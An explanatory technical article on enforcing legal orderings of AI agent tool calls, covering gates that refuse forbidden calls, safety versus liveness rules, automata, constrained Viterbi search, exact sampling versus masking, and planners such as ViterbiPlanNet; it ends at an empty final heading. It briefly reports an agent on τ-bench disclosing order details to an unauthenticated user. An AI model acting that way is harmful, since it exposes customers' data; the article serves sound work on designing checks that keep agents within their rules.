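# Keeping an AI agent's tool calls in a legal order: what can be enforced, what can be optimised exactly, and what is intractable

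## What it means for an agent's tool calls to be in a legal order

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act: look up an order, send an email, delete a file, issue a refund. The model produces only text. When that text names a tool and supplies its arguments, other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. Each such action is a tool call. Many calls that are harmless on their own do damage in the wrong order. For example, customer-service agents routinely issue refunds and ask customers to identify themselves, but a refund issued before anyone has verified the customer's identity may go to a thief. Computing has long had rules about order, and the theory behind them was largely in place by 2000. Language models add a component that proposes actions by probability and sometimes proposes a forbidden one even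 when its instructions state the rule.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, write that it parses the model's output, executes the tool that the model selected, and appends the result to the next request. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, divide this loop into five steps, which makes it easier to see where a rule can be applied. The model generates text, the harness finds a tool call in that text, the tool runs, its output goes back into the model's input, and the loop starts again. When the model's text contains no call, the run ends and the text goes to the user.

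A tool call changes something in the outside world, such as a database entry or a bank balance, only when the tool runs. Until then, a proposed refund is a string of characters, and a program placed just before execution, called a gate, can discard it, wasting only some computation.

The list of calls made so far, with their results, is the trace. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) store each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Fu and colleagues split each call into two events, the call and the return. The split matters for a gate, which must decide on a proposed call before it has a result. A rule can therefore depend on the results of earlier calls but not on the result of the proposed one, and Kamath and colleagues build that restriction into their rule language. Earlier results do need checking, as in one of their rules, where an authentication counts only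 if the tool returned something other than "user not found".

### Three calls

A customer-service agent with three tools can illustrate most of what follows. Write S for a search of the public help pages, A for authenticating the customer, and R for a refund. A run is a string of these letters. In SAR, the agent searches, authenticates and refunds. SRA contains the same calls, but the agent issues the refund before authenticating the customer. Kamath and colleagues saw an agent make a similar mistake on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, when it disclosed order details to a user it had never authenticated.

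The mistake can't be detected from the refund call alone. A call is well formed if it names an existing tool and supplies the arguments that tool expects, each of the right type; a refund of "ten" where the tool expects a number is malformed. A call is well ordered if the trace before it permits it. The R in SAR and the R in SRA can be identical and well formed, yet only one of them is legal. Kamath and colleagues therefore use a simple type check for the arguments and, once the call is complete, a separate procedure that examines it together with the trace.

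### Kinds of ordering rule

An ordering rule specifies which sequences of calls are allowed, and a complete sequence that satisfies every rule is a legal sequence. Practitioners mostly need the same few kinds of rule. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications for hardware, databases, avionics and other systems, and matched 92% of them to a short list of patterns. Five kinds of rule matter for agents.

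| Kind of rule | Example | A run that breaks it | Where the violation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate succession | Every refund comes directly after an authentication | ASR | At R |
| Some time before | An authentication precedes any refund | SRA | At R |
| Eventually after | The agent closes every file it opens | open, read, end of run | When the run ends |
| At most once | One refund per run | ARR | At the second R |
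| Matching arguments | Refunds go only to the customer who authenticated | A for Li, R for García | At R |

A rule about immediate succession can constrain what comes directly before a call or what comes directly after it. "Every refund comes directly after an authentication" lets the agent authenticate and then do something else, which "every authentication leads directly to a refund" forbids. The run ASR breaks the second rule at the search and the first at the refund. Papers name these rules differently. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) uses "chain succession" for the rule about what must come next, while *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) calls that rule "chain response" and uses "chain succession" for both directions at once. Both papers formalise "directly preceded by" as a condition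 on each call and its successor. The first call in a run is not a successor, so a run that opens with a refund satisfies the formula even though no authentication came before it.

The rule in the refund example is "some time before", which Dwyer and colleagues describe as enabling, in that an authentication enables refunds. They warn that the relation is not one-to-one, so ARRR is legal even though it has three refunds and only one authentication. A designer who wants a fresh authentication for each refund has to add a rule, for instance that at most one refund may occur between one authentication and the next. Dwyer and colleagues call the part of a run to which a rule applies its scope. In their example, a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. This rule is easy to understand in English, but writing it in linear temporal logic, the usual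 formal notation for such rules, takes five nested "until" operators.

Limits on how often a call may occur are simpler. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) lists the general form, "at most *m* times", and *m* = 1 gives "at most once". Checking such a rule requires a count that stops at *m*.

Rules that match arguments require more memory. To check that the agent reads only files it has opened, a gate has to keep a list of open files. To check refunds against customers, it has to keep a list of the customers who have authenticated. Sometimes even the full trace isn't enough to check a rule. Kamath and colleagues encode a τ-bench rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The original method may not appear in the trace, so their system looks it up in the shop's records before allowing the call.

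### Safety and liveness

The last column of the table contains one odd entry. If an agent issues a refund before authentication, the violation occurs at a specific call, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. But a file that is still open may be closed by a later call, so an unfinished run can't establish that the agent has violated the requirement to close it.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the difference precisely in *Defining Liveness*. A rule is a safety rule if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies the rule. It is a liveness rule if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. Informally, safety rules forbid something bad and liveness rules require something good. Many rules do both, and Alpern and Schneider proved that any rule of this type is the combination of one safety rule and one liveness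 rule. For example, "search, and do nothing else, until you authenticate" combines a safety rule that forbids any call other than a search before the first authentication with a liveness rule that requires an authentication to happen eventually.

Their definitions concern infinite runs, and they treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state forever. Agents do stop, so a liveness rule for an agent is decided when the run ends, which is why Elkoussy and Perez postpone checking such rules until then.

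A gate that only watches an agent and halts it before a violation cannot enforce a liveness rule. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such mechanisms can enforce only safety rules. In the file example, halting an agent that has not closed its file guarantees that the file stays open. One remedy is to add a deadline. "Close every file within ten calls of opening it" is a safety rule, because a violation is visible as soon as the tenth call has passed without a close. Schneider similarly notes that a maximum waiting time for a shared resource turns a promise of eventual service into something a monitor can check. Another remedy is a more powerful monitor that inserts the missing call itself.

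Schneider also observed that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a laxer one too, but may block harmless runs. In the extreme case, the rule forbids every action. An agent that never acts breaks no safety rule, so zero violations alone are weak evidence that an enforcement method works well.

### A machine with two states

To enforce "authenticate some time before any refund", a gate only needs to track whether an authentication has happened, so it does not have to reread the whole trace at every call. An automaton is a machine that tracks such facts using a finite set of states. It reads the calls one by one and moves between states according to a fixed table.

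Two states are enough for this rule, "not yet authenticated", where the machine starts, and "authenticated". In the first state, S leaves the machine where it is, A moves it to "authenticated", and R has no transition, so the gate must refuse the call. In the second state, all three calls are permitted and the machine stays there. On SAR, the machine stays in the first state after S, moves to "authenticated" after A, and permits the refund. On SRA, the gate refuses the second call. Each call takes one look-up, however long the trace is.

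(A failed authentication must not count as A here, so the machine moves only after the tool has reported success.)

Schneider's first example is a similar rule, which bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Reading the file removes a permission, whereas authentication grants one. His machines may have infinitely many states, but finitely many are enough for rules about tool names. They are also enough for rules about arguments if the customers or files come from a fixed list, although the number of states can then become very large.

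We can also use an automaton to check whether a partial run can still be completed legally. Suppose a run must contain a refund, every refund must come directly after an authentication, and the agent may authenticate at most once. If the run begins AS, each rule could still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies all three, because a refund now needs a new authentication directly before it and the agent has used its only one. AS is therefore a dead end, a partial sequence that breaks no rule yet but can no longer be completed legally. SA is a completable prefix, since adding R completes it legally.

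One can find dead ends by combining the rules into a single automaton and marking the states in which the run may legally stop. One then works backwards, marking every state that has a move to a marked state, until no more can be marked. No legal ending can be reached from the remaining states, so a gate that refuses every call leading to one of them keeps the run out of this kind of dead end. Kamath and colleagues test for the same thing with a logic solver instead of an automaton, counting a trace as compliant if at least one continuation satisfies the rules. The test shows only that such a continuation exists, and it may still fail in practice if a tool doesn't work or the customer can't remember a password.

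### Four questions, and what they cost

Four questions apply to any method that enforces ordering rules. Is each call legal? Is the prefix completable? Is the resulting sequence the best legal one? If the agent samples sequences at random, as language models normally do, do the legal ones appear in the right proportions? The last two questions depend on the policy, which is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next call given the trace.

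A small invented policy shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Each run has two calls. The policy first proposes S with probability 0.6 or A with probability 0.4. After S, it proposes R with probability 0.9 or A with probability 0.1. After A, it proposes R with probability 0.9 or S with probability 0.1. The probabilities of the four possible runs are therefore 0.54 for SR, 0.36 for AR, 0.06 for SA and 0.04 for AS. The only rule is that authentication (A) must come some time before any refund (R), so SR is illegal and the other three are legal. There are no dead ends.

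If "best" means most probable, the best legal sequence is AR. An agent that takes the most probable legal call at each step produces SA instead, because it starts with S and then takes A, since R is forbidden after S. SA is legal, and the agent could reach a legal completion at every step, but SA is one-sixth as probable as AR and doesn't give the customer a refund.

A similar difficulty arises when the agent chooses its calls at random. The three legal sequences have a total probability of 0.46. Exact conditioning divides each sequence's probability by that total, which keeps their proportions and gives AR 78% of the time, SA 13% and AS 9%. The more common technique, masking, sets the probability of a forbidden call to zero at each step and rescales the others. Under masking, every run that starts with S must continue with A, so SA comes up 60% of the time, AR 36% and AS 4%. Masking prevents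 every illegal refund, but it considerably changes the proportions of the legal sequences.

The possible sequences of two calls can be listed by hand, but with three tools and twenty calls there are about 3.5 billion, so whether a method is usable depends on whether it can avoid listing them all. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. It is #P-hard if such an algorithm would yield one for counting the solutions to every problem of that kind. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

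Finding the best legal sequence means finding one maximum, and when that is intractable, the problem is usually NP-hard. Getting the proportions right requires a total over all legal sequences, like the 0.46 above, and the corresponding hardness result for totals is #P-hardness.

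## Viterbi search: finding the best legal sequence exactly

In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring sequence exactly, without listing every sequence, if each call's score depends only on its position in the run and on the call just before it. With a small change, the algorithm finds the highest-scoring sequence that satisfies the ordering rules.

### The recursion

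The customer-service agent from the earlier example can use the calls S (search), A (authenticate) and R (refund). It will make three calls, and a model has scored each possible call at each step.

| Step | S | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The score of a sequence is the product of its calls' scores. Suppose every refund must come directly after an authentication, so a sequence can't start with a refund.

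Without that rule, the best sequence is SSR, which uses the highest-scoring call at every step and scores 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. SSR is illegal because the refund follows a search. An agent that works from left to right and takes the highest-scoring legal call each time also begins with SS. At the third step, masking removes R, so the agent takes A and ends with 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. It should have authenticated at the second step, but it chose that call before looking at the third step's scores.

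Viterbi's algorithm avoids the mistake by keeping the best partial sequence for each call that a sequence might end in. If two partial sequences have the same length and end in the same call, the same continuations are legal for both and add the same scores. The one with the lower score will still have the lower score after any continuation, so the algorithm can drop it.

Write V(t, j) for the best score of any legal sequence of t calls that ends in call j. Let allowed(i, j) be 1 if j may directly follow i, and 0 if it may not. Then

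V(t, j) = score(t, j) × max over i of [ V(t − 1, i) × allowed(i, j) ].

At step 1, V is the call's score, or 0 if a run isn't allowed to start with that call. For each later entry, the algorithm also stores a backpointer, which is the predecessor i that gave the maximum. The completed table below shows the backpointers in brackets.

| Last call | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.6 | 0.30 (S) | 0.030 (S) |
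| A | 0.3 | 0.12 (S) | 0.060 (S) |
| R | 0 | 0.09 (A) | 0.084 (A) |

R may follow only A, so the algorithm computes the entry for R at step 3 from the 0.12 in the row for A, even though the best partial sequence after two steps is SS, with 0.30. The entry is 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, the highest number in the last column. The backpointers from it lead to A and then to S, so the best legal sequence is SAR.

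Practitioners often use beam search instead, which keeps the *k* best partial sequences whatever call they end in. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, point out that such methods cannot recover a best sequence whose opening looked unlikely. In the refund example, a beam of two fails this way. After two steps it holds SS (0.30) and AS (0.15), neither of which permits a refund next, and it ends with SSA just as the greedy agent did. The best sequence starts with SA, which ranked third with 0.12 and was dropped. Viterbi's algorithm keeps SA because no other two-call sequence ending in A scores higher.

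### A ready-made implementation

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes the algorithm in its text package as *text.viterbi_constrained_sequence*. The operation takes a table of scores for each step and, optionally, two square tables with a row and a column for each state. One holds true or false for each pair, according to whether the column's state may follow the row's. The other holds weights that multiply the score of a transition, so a designer can discourage a pair of calls without forbidding it.

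A table of pairs says nothing about the first call, which has no predecessor. A refund could therefore open the run. To prevent that, a user can switch on an imaginary state before the first call and after the last. The table for the refund rule then looks like this:

| From | to S | to A | to R | to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | yes | no | – |
| S | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
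| R | yes | yes | no | yes |

The last column can also express a simple liveness rule. If a designer changes its entries for S and A to "no", every run has to end in a refund. This rule is easy to enforce because the algorithm plans the whole run, including its end, before anything executes. Some combinations of rules leave no legal sequence. For example, a one-call run can't satisfy both the refund rule and the requirement to end in a refund. The operation marks an impossible sequence with −1.

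The documentation's one-line summary calls the operation "greedy", but the description below it says that the operation returns the legal sequence with the highest product according to the Viterbi algorithm. The example on the page doesn't show which is correct, because both methods give the printed answer when calculated by hand. Running the operation on the refund scores would show this, because a greedy method returns SSA and the Viterbi algorithm returns SAR.

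The operation can also add the logarithms of the scores instead of multiplying the scores. This matters in long runs because the product can become too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to store, as with 1,100 scores of 0.5, whose product is about 10⁻³³¹. Logarithms preserve the ranking, and an illegal transition gets minus infinity instead of zero.

### Models that supply such scores

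In a linear-chain model, each item in a sequence interacts directly only with its neighbours. The two main kinds are hidden Markov models and conditional random fields.

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol in each. *Improving Viterbi is Hard* (Backurs and Tzamos, 2016) defines the model by two tables, one giving the probability of moving from state *u* to state *v* and the other the probability of seeing symbol *s* in state *u*. Given a series of symbols, Viterbi's algorithm finds the most likely series of states. An auditor who had only a record of an agent's network traffic could treat the calls as the hidden states and the traffic as the symbols. A transition with probability zero would then forbid one call from directly following another.

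A conditional random field doesn't model how the input came about. It scores a sequence of labels directly, given the whole input. Papay, Klinger and Padó (2021), in *Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages*, write the probability of labels y for input x as proportional to

exp( Σ g(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) + Σ h(x, yᵢ, i) ).

The function h scores each label at its position, and g scores each pair of neighbouring labels. For tool calls, x would be the customer's request and y the sequence of calls. The scores 0.6, 0.3 and so on in the example are values of exp(h), while g is 0 for a legal pair and minus infinity for an illegal one. Since h may depend on the entire input, a large neural network can compute it. The only restriction is that labels affect one another through neighbouring pairs.

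That restriction is still severe. Niculae and colleagues contrast these global models with incremental models, which predict each item from everything before it. Incremental models can express more, but finding their most probable sequence is infeasible in general. An ordinary language model is incremental. It can assign quite different probabilities to what follows two traces that end in the same call, so Viterbi's algorithm can't safely discard the lower-scoring trace. The algorithm also needs the scores for the third call before the first has run, so those scores can't depend on what the tools will return.

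### Rules that look further back

A table of pairs can express the strict refund rule because that rule concerns only neighbouring calls. It cannot express the more usual rule, that an authentication must come some time before any refund. Under this rule ASR is legal, so the table has to allow R after S. SSA is also legal, so the table has to allow a run to start with S and S to follow S. But such a table also allows SSR, in which the agent never authenticates the customer.

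The missing information is whether an authentication has happened, which the two-state automaton for this rule tracks. The product construction adds this information by running the automaton alongside the sequence and treating each pair of last call and automaton state as one state. Three calls and two automaton states make six pairs, but legal runs reach only four. The other two are unreachable because a successful authentication always puts the automaton in its authenticated state, and the automaton rejects any refund before a successful authentication.

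The recursion stays the same, with combined states in place of calls.

| Last call and automaton state | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, not yet authenticated | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| S, authenticated | 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| A, authenticated | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| R, authenticated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.105 |

S now has two rows, so the table keeps AS, with a score of 0.15, even though SS scores higher. At the third step, R may follow any authenticated state. The best of these is AS, which gives ASR a score of 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. ASR is the optimum, and it beats SAR because it authenticates at the step where doing so lowers the score least. Greedy choice with masking still gives SSA.

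Papay and colleagues use the same construction for conditional random fields, but their new labels are the edges of the automaton. Each edge consists of the state before a symbol, the symbol, and the state after it. Two edges may be neighbours only if the first ends in the state where the second begins. The sequence must also begin in the automaton's starting state and end in a state where stopping is legal. Sequences that meet these conditions keep their original scores. They give the example of a labelling rule that requires an even number of marked passages in a text, which no table of neighbouring labels could enforce.

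They require the automaton to accept each legal sequence by exactly one path. If a sequence had two paths, any calculation that adds up probabilities would count it twice. An automaton whose next state depends only on its present state and the next call, like the one for refunds, meets this condition automatically. Any other finite automaton has an equivalent that meets it, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete for arbitrary rules. Papay and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the rules to build a small automaton by hand, for instance one that counts how often a label has occurred.

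A designer can impose the rules during training or only when the model is used. Papay and colleagues proved that imposing them during training never gives a worse fit to the data, and found that it can give a substantially better one. A model trained without the rules may have to learn to avoid sequences that the automaton would exclude anyway. Some planners also run Viterbi's algorithm during training.

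### What the search costs

At each step, the algorithm examines every possible predecessor of every state, so with T steps and n states the work is proportional to T × n². For twenty calls to three tools under the strict refund rule, that is about 180 look-ups, whereas checking every possible sequence would mean examining 3.5 billion of them.

Forbidden transitions need no look-up, so the number of look-ups falls to T × m if only m transitions are possible, as Backurs and Tzamos note. This helps with product constructions, where most pairs of combined states don't connect. The four reachable states in the refund example have 11 legal transitions between them, so twenty calls take about 220 look-ups. However, n here counts combined states, and each rule added to the product can multiply it.

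Researchers have tried for decades to improve on T × n², but for arbitrary models they have gained only small factors, such as log n. Backurs and Tzamos offer an explanation by proving that an algorithm with a running time of, say, T × n^1.99 would refute a well-known conjecture about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The best known algorithms for that problem take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of points, and the conjecture is that no algorithm can lower the exponent.

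Backurs and Tzamos base their proof on another network problem that is equally hard, finding the triangle with the lowest total weight when every connection has a weight. They divide the points into three groups and build a hidden Markov model with a waiting state at each end. The observations represent the points *u* of the first group in turn. A path through the model starts in one waiting state and must finish in the other. It can cross only while the observations represent a single *u*, and it passes through a point *v* from the second group and a point *w* from the third. They set the weights so that the crossing has the same total weight as the triangle *u*, *v*, *w*. The path with the lowest weight therefore identifies the triangle with the lowest weight, so a much faster Viterbi algorithm would also solve the triangle problem much faster.

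The bound limits how far anyone can speed up the search, but the search is already practical. With 100 states and 50 calls, the algorithm needs about half a million look-ups, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The bound also has exceptions. Backurs and Tzamos have a somewhat faster randomised algorithm for transition scores that take only a few distinct values, and a table that only marks pairs as allowed or forbidden has just two values.

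### From the best sequence to the right proportions

The same recursion solves the sampling problem if sums replace maxima. The algorithm adds up the scores of all legal predecessors instead of keeping only the best, and the last column then gives the total score of all legal sequences. Niculae and colleagues present one short program with three variants, which find the best sequence, compute the total and draw a random sample. All three take time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

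For exact conditioning, it is convenient to work backwards, computing for each step and automaton state the probability that the run will end legally if the policy continues unrestricted. In the earlier example, an authentication must come some time before any refund, and we can treat the scores as probabilities. An agent that has authenticated always ends legally. An agent that has not, with one call left, ends legally if it picks S or A, with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. With two calls left, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35, where the first term covers searching now and then making a legal last call, and the second covers authenticating now.

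The sampler multiplies the probability of each call by the probability of a legal ending after it. For the opening call, this gives S a weight of 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and A a weight of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. These sum to 0.51, so 51% of unrestricted runs would be legal. Exact conditioning divides each weight by this total, so it opens with A 59% of the time. Masking opens with A 33% of the time because it does not account for how many runs that open with S later make an illegal refund. The optimal sequence, ASR, makes up only 21% of the exact samples, so the best sequence can be far from typical.

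*Exact Sampling for Regular and Markov Constraints With Belief Propagation* (Papadopoulos, Pachet and colleagues, 2015) showed how to do this kind of sampling for Markov models, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, under any rule that a finite automaton can check. Belief propagation is the general name for passing such totals from each step to its neighbour.

*Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) extended the method to variable-order Markov models, which have a longer and more flexible memory. Such a model predicts the next symbol from the longest stretch of recent history that it has seen in its training data, so its order (the number of earlier symbols it takes into account) can vary between predictions. The combined state now has to contain that whole stretch and the state of the automaton.

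A small example of Pachet's shows what happens when a sampler looks only at the last number. A model trained on short number sequences has produced 0, 1 and must produce two more numbers, the second of which has to be 4. It gives 2 a probability of 10/21 and 3 a probability of 11/21. In the training data, 4 always follows 0, 1, 2 but follows 0, 1, 3 only once in eleven cases, so exact conditioning chooses 2 with probability 10/11. Masking leaves the original probabilities unchanged, because a 4 is possible either way. The training data also contain a thousand copies each of 6, 2, 5 and 6, 3, 4, so overall 4 almost always follows 3 and rarely follows 2. A sampler that estimates the chance of a 4 from the last number alone therefore does much worse than masking, choosing 3 about 99% of the time when the correct figure is 9%.

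Longer memories could make the number of states grow exponentially. An alphabet of 25 symbols has 244 million possible stretches of six. Pachet avoids most of them by keeping only stretches that occur in the training data and that legal runs can reach. He tested this on a Bach prelude of 592 notes, requiring each new 32-note sequence to end on a C and copy no five consecutive notes from the original. For stretches of up to six notes, the combined machine had 1,205 reachable states and 83,207 transitions. Preparing it took less than a tenth of a second, and generating each sample took less than half a millisecond. No sample broke a rule.

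In the speed test, the generator picked the longest stretch at each note that could still lead to a legal ending, so the test did not condition one fixed model. The stretch was two notes long in about 97% of cases. When Pachet conditioned a fixed model that always used the longest known stretch, he found that no legal sequence existed once stretches could be three notes or more, because the model could do little except copy. He checked the method's exactness separately, on examples small enough to list every sequence, and the totals and probabilities agreed. The construction works for any finite set of symbols, so tool calls could replace notes, but he tested it only on small numerical examples and music.

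Rules can also make a pattern less or more likely without forbidding or requiring it. In *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (2026), Pachet multiplies a sequence's probability by exp(βR), where R measures how much of a given pattern the sequence contains. A negative β discourages the pattern and a positive β encourages it. Sampling from the adjusted probabilities is still exact. An agent designer could use this to halve a run's weight for each redundant search, without forbidding such searches.

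Some kinds of rule make exact sampling computationally hard. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2017) shows that it becomes #P-complete if the rules require chosen pairs of positions to hold the same symbol, or if a grammar defines the legal sequences. The paper also identifies special cases of both that remain tractable.

### Legal and optimal, but possibly wrong

Viterbi's algorithm returns a sequence that satisfies every rule the designer has encoded and scores at least as high under the model as any other legal sequence of the same length. To let runs end early, a designer can add a "done" call that only another "done" may follow.

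The algorithm always finds the legal sequence with the highest score, but that sequence can still be the wrong one if the model's scores are poor. Under the strict refund rule, if the model had shifted 0.1 from A to S at the second step of the example, the optimum would be SSA, with 0.072, and the customer would get no refund. A plan also assumes that its calls will succeed. If the authentication in SAR fails, the agent has to return to the unauthenticated state and search again over the remaining steps.

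OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, shows both the strength and the limits of this guarantee. It finds personal data in text so that other software can mask it. It labels text instead of calling tools, but the labels have to follow ordering rules. The model card lists eight categories, such as private person, private address and secret (OpenAI, 2026). Each category has four labels, three for the beginning, inside and end of a passage and one for a passage of a single token (a word or part of a word). One more label for everything else brings the total number of labels to 33.

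By the usual meaning of these labels, "beginning of a name" can be followed only by "inside a name" or "end of a name", and a new passage can't begin until the current one has ended. Only 321 of the 1,089 possible pairs of neighbouring labels are legal. Because each rule concerns only neighbouring labels, Viterbi's algorithm needs no separate automaton. The label "inside a name", for example, already records that a name is still open. For the longest text the model accepts, 128,000 tokens, the decoder considers about 41 million legal transitions.

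According to the model card, the neural network scores all 33 labels for every token, and a constrained Viterbi decoder then picks the best legal sequence. OpenAI explains that choosing the top label for each token separately can produce fragmented passages with inconsistent boundaries. Users can mask more or less text by adjusting six numbers that change the scores of certain kinds of transition, such as from ordinary text into a private passage. Software Mansion's *Interface: ViterbiBiases* describes another implementation, in which setting all six to zero leaves a decoder that enforces only the validity of the labels. The company's *Function: viterbiDecode()* adds an option that forces the last passage to close. Its documentation advises using this option only where the text ends, because a name may continue from one excerpt into the next.

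OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version of the filter in its own work. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that on a public test set, 94% of what the released version flagged was personal data according to the test's labels, and that it found 98% of the personal data there. Correcting mistakes in the test set raised the 94% to almost 97%. According to the model card, the filter may miss uncommon names and new formats of passwords, mask public places by mistake, or misplace the boundaries of a passage. The decoder cannot prevent these errors, because a sequence of labels can contain any of them and still be legal.

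## ViterbiPlanNet and GRAFT: training planners on a graph of legal steps

In the examples so far, the search applied the rules to scores from a model that had already been trained. The rules can also be used during training, which Papay and colleagues found could help conditional random fields. Two experiments from 2026 try this with neural planners. Both start from a graph in which an edge leads from each step to every step that may directly follow it. This graph holds the same information as the table of permitted pairs used in Viterbi search. ViterbiPlanNet keeps the graph outside the neural network and uses it for every plan. GRAFT trains a language model on the graph, and the model then plans without it.

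### Planning from two video clips

*ViterbiPlanNet* (Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari, 2026) addresses a planning problem from computer vision. The system receives a short clip of the starting situation and another of the goal, and has to name the actions that lead from one to the other. The number of actions is fixed in advance. For a sandwich, the plan might be to place the bottom slice of bread, add turkey, add lettuce and place the top slice. Choosing these actions is the same kind of problem as choosing a sequence of tool calls.

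To build the graph, the researchers estimate how often each action follows each other action in the training videos. For instance, adding turkey might follow placing the bottom slice with probability 0.8. A pair that never occurs in the videos gets no edge, which is equivalent to a probability of zero. The graph then stays fixed.

The neural network outputs only a table of scores, with one number between 0 and 1 for each action at each step. A plan's score is the product of its step scores and the graph's transition probabilities, and the Viterbi recursion finds the plan with the highest score. The network therefore doesn't have to learn which orders are possible. In one of the paper's examples, it can give "pour egg" a fair score at the third step, but the graph has no edge from stirring the mixture to pouring an egg, so the recursion won't choose a plan with that order. Leaving the order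 to the graph keeps the system small, at five to seven million parameters.

The graph does not restrict the first action, because the model treats all first actions as equally likely. An agent designer who copied the method would have to add a start state.

### A Viterbi search that can be trained

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how a slight change in each parameter would change the error. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Viterbi's algorithm prevents this because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the best sequence the same. When every refund must come directly after an authentication, the best sequence in the earlier example is SAR (search, authenticate, refund), with a score of 0.084, and the runner-up is SSA, with 0.060. If the score for A at the second step rises from 0.20 to 0.21, SAR still wins. If the correct answer were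 SSA, the gradient would be zero and would not show which scores to change.

Mensch and Blondel (2018), in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, removed the obstacle by replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation. One version is

smooth max(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ log Σ exp(xᵢ / γ).

The result changes slightly whenever any input changes. The choice of predecessor becomes smooth too. Each state stores a share for every possible predecessor, proportional to exp(xᵢ / γ), instead of the ordinary algorithm's single backpointer. Following the shares backwards gives a "soft plan", which assigns a probability to every action at every step.

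The number γ controls the amount of smoothing, which lets training move weight gradually from one sequence to another. With γ = 1 and logarithms of the scores as inputs, each legal sequence receives a weight proportional to its score, as in the version of the recursion that uses sums. In the refund example, SAR then has 25% of the weight. With γ = 0.1 it has about 97%, and as γ approaches zero the result approaches the ordinary Viterbi solution.

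A forbidden transition has a score of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and Mensch and Blondel show that an input of minus infinity receives a share of exactly zero. ViterbiPlanNet's published equations apply the smooth maximum to the scores themselves instead of their logarithms. A missing edge therefore enters as 0 and keeps a positive share, because exp(0) is 1. At the third step of the refund example, only A may precede R. The three predecessors S, A and R would enter as 0, 0.12 and 0, and their shares would be 32%, 36% and 32%. So during training, the layer favours legal transitions but does not exclude illegal ones. An ordinary Viterbi search excludes them at the end, when it produces the final plan.

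### Does it help to add the graph late?

Seminara and colleagues tested what the graph contributes on CrossTask, a collection of 2,750 videos covering 18 tasks. They trained one network through the smooth Viterbi layer and another without it, then generated three-step plans with each, both with and without an ordinary Viterbi search. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Network trained through Viterbi? | How it chooses the plan | Exact plans | Correct steps |
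|---|---|---|---|
| No | Best action at each step | 32.47% | 60.63% |
| No | Viterbi search | 32.99% | 58.57% |
| Yes | Best action at each step | 20.05% | 54.61% |
| Yes | Viterbi search | 38.09% | 63.05% |

Adding the search to a finished network raised the share of exact plans by only half a percentage point and lowered the share of correct individual steps by two points. When the network had also been trained through the search, the share of exact plans was more than five points higher. The complete system runs the smooth layer before the final search, which brings that share to 38.45%.

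The third row shows that the trained network depends on the graph. Its scores are poor predictions on their own because it relies on the search to order the steps. The ordinary network had already learned much of the graph, and in the example the paper plots, its predictions follow the transition probabilities. This may explain why the late search helped so little, since multiplying those predictions by the transition probabilities counts the same evidence twice.

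The ablation is good evidence that this network should be trained with the graph, but weaker evidence against adding structure after training in general. On plans of four, five and six steps, adding an ordinary Viterbi search after training slightly reduced the share of exact plans. The smooth version of the search, also added after training, raised the share by about three points at each length, for example from 4.7% to 7.6% at six steps. SCHEMA, an earlier planner of similar size, uses the graph only after training. At three steps the graph raises its share by 3.3 points to 37.24%, just over a point below the complete ViterbiPlanNet. At six steps the two planners are almost level, at 10.2% and 10.4%.

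It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from legality. The search uses the graph's probabilities as well as its missing edges, so it favours common orders among the legal ones. A plan counts as "exact" only if it matches what the person in the video did, so a different plan that would have worked is scored as a failure.

The graph is not enough without a good model of the task. A beam search over the graph, guided by a model that guessed only the first and last actions, found 22.4% of the three-step plans. Adding a written description of the graph to a language model's prompt did not help either. Qwen3-30B, which has about 5,000 times as many parameters as ViterbiPlanNet, scored 23.4% without the graph and 23.3% with it.

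### Teaching a language model the graph

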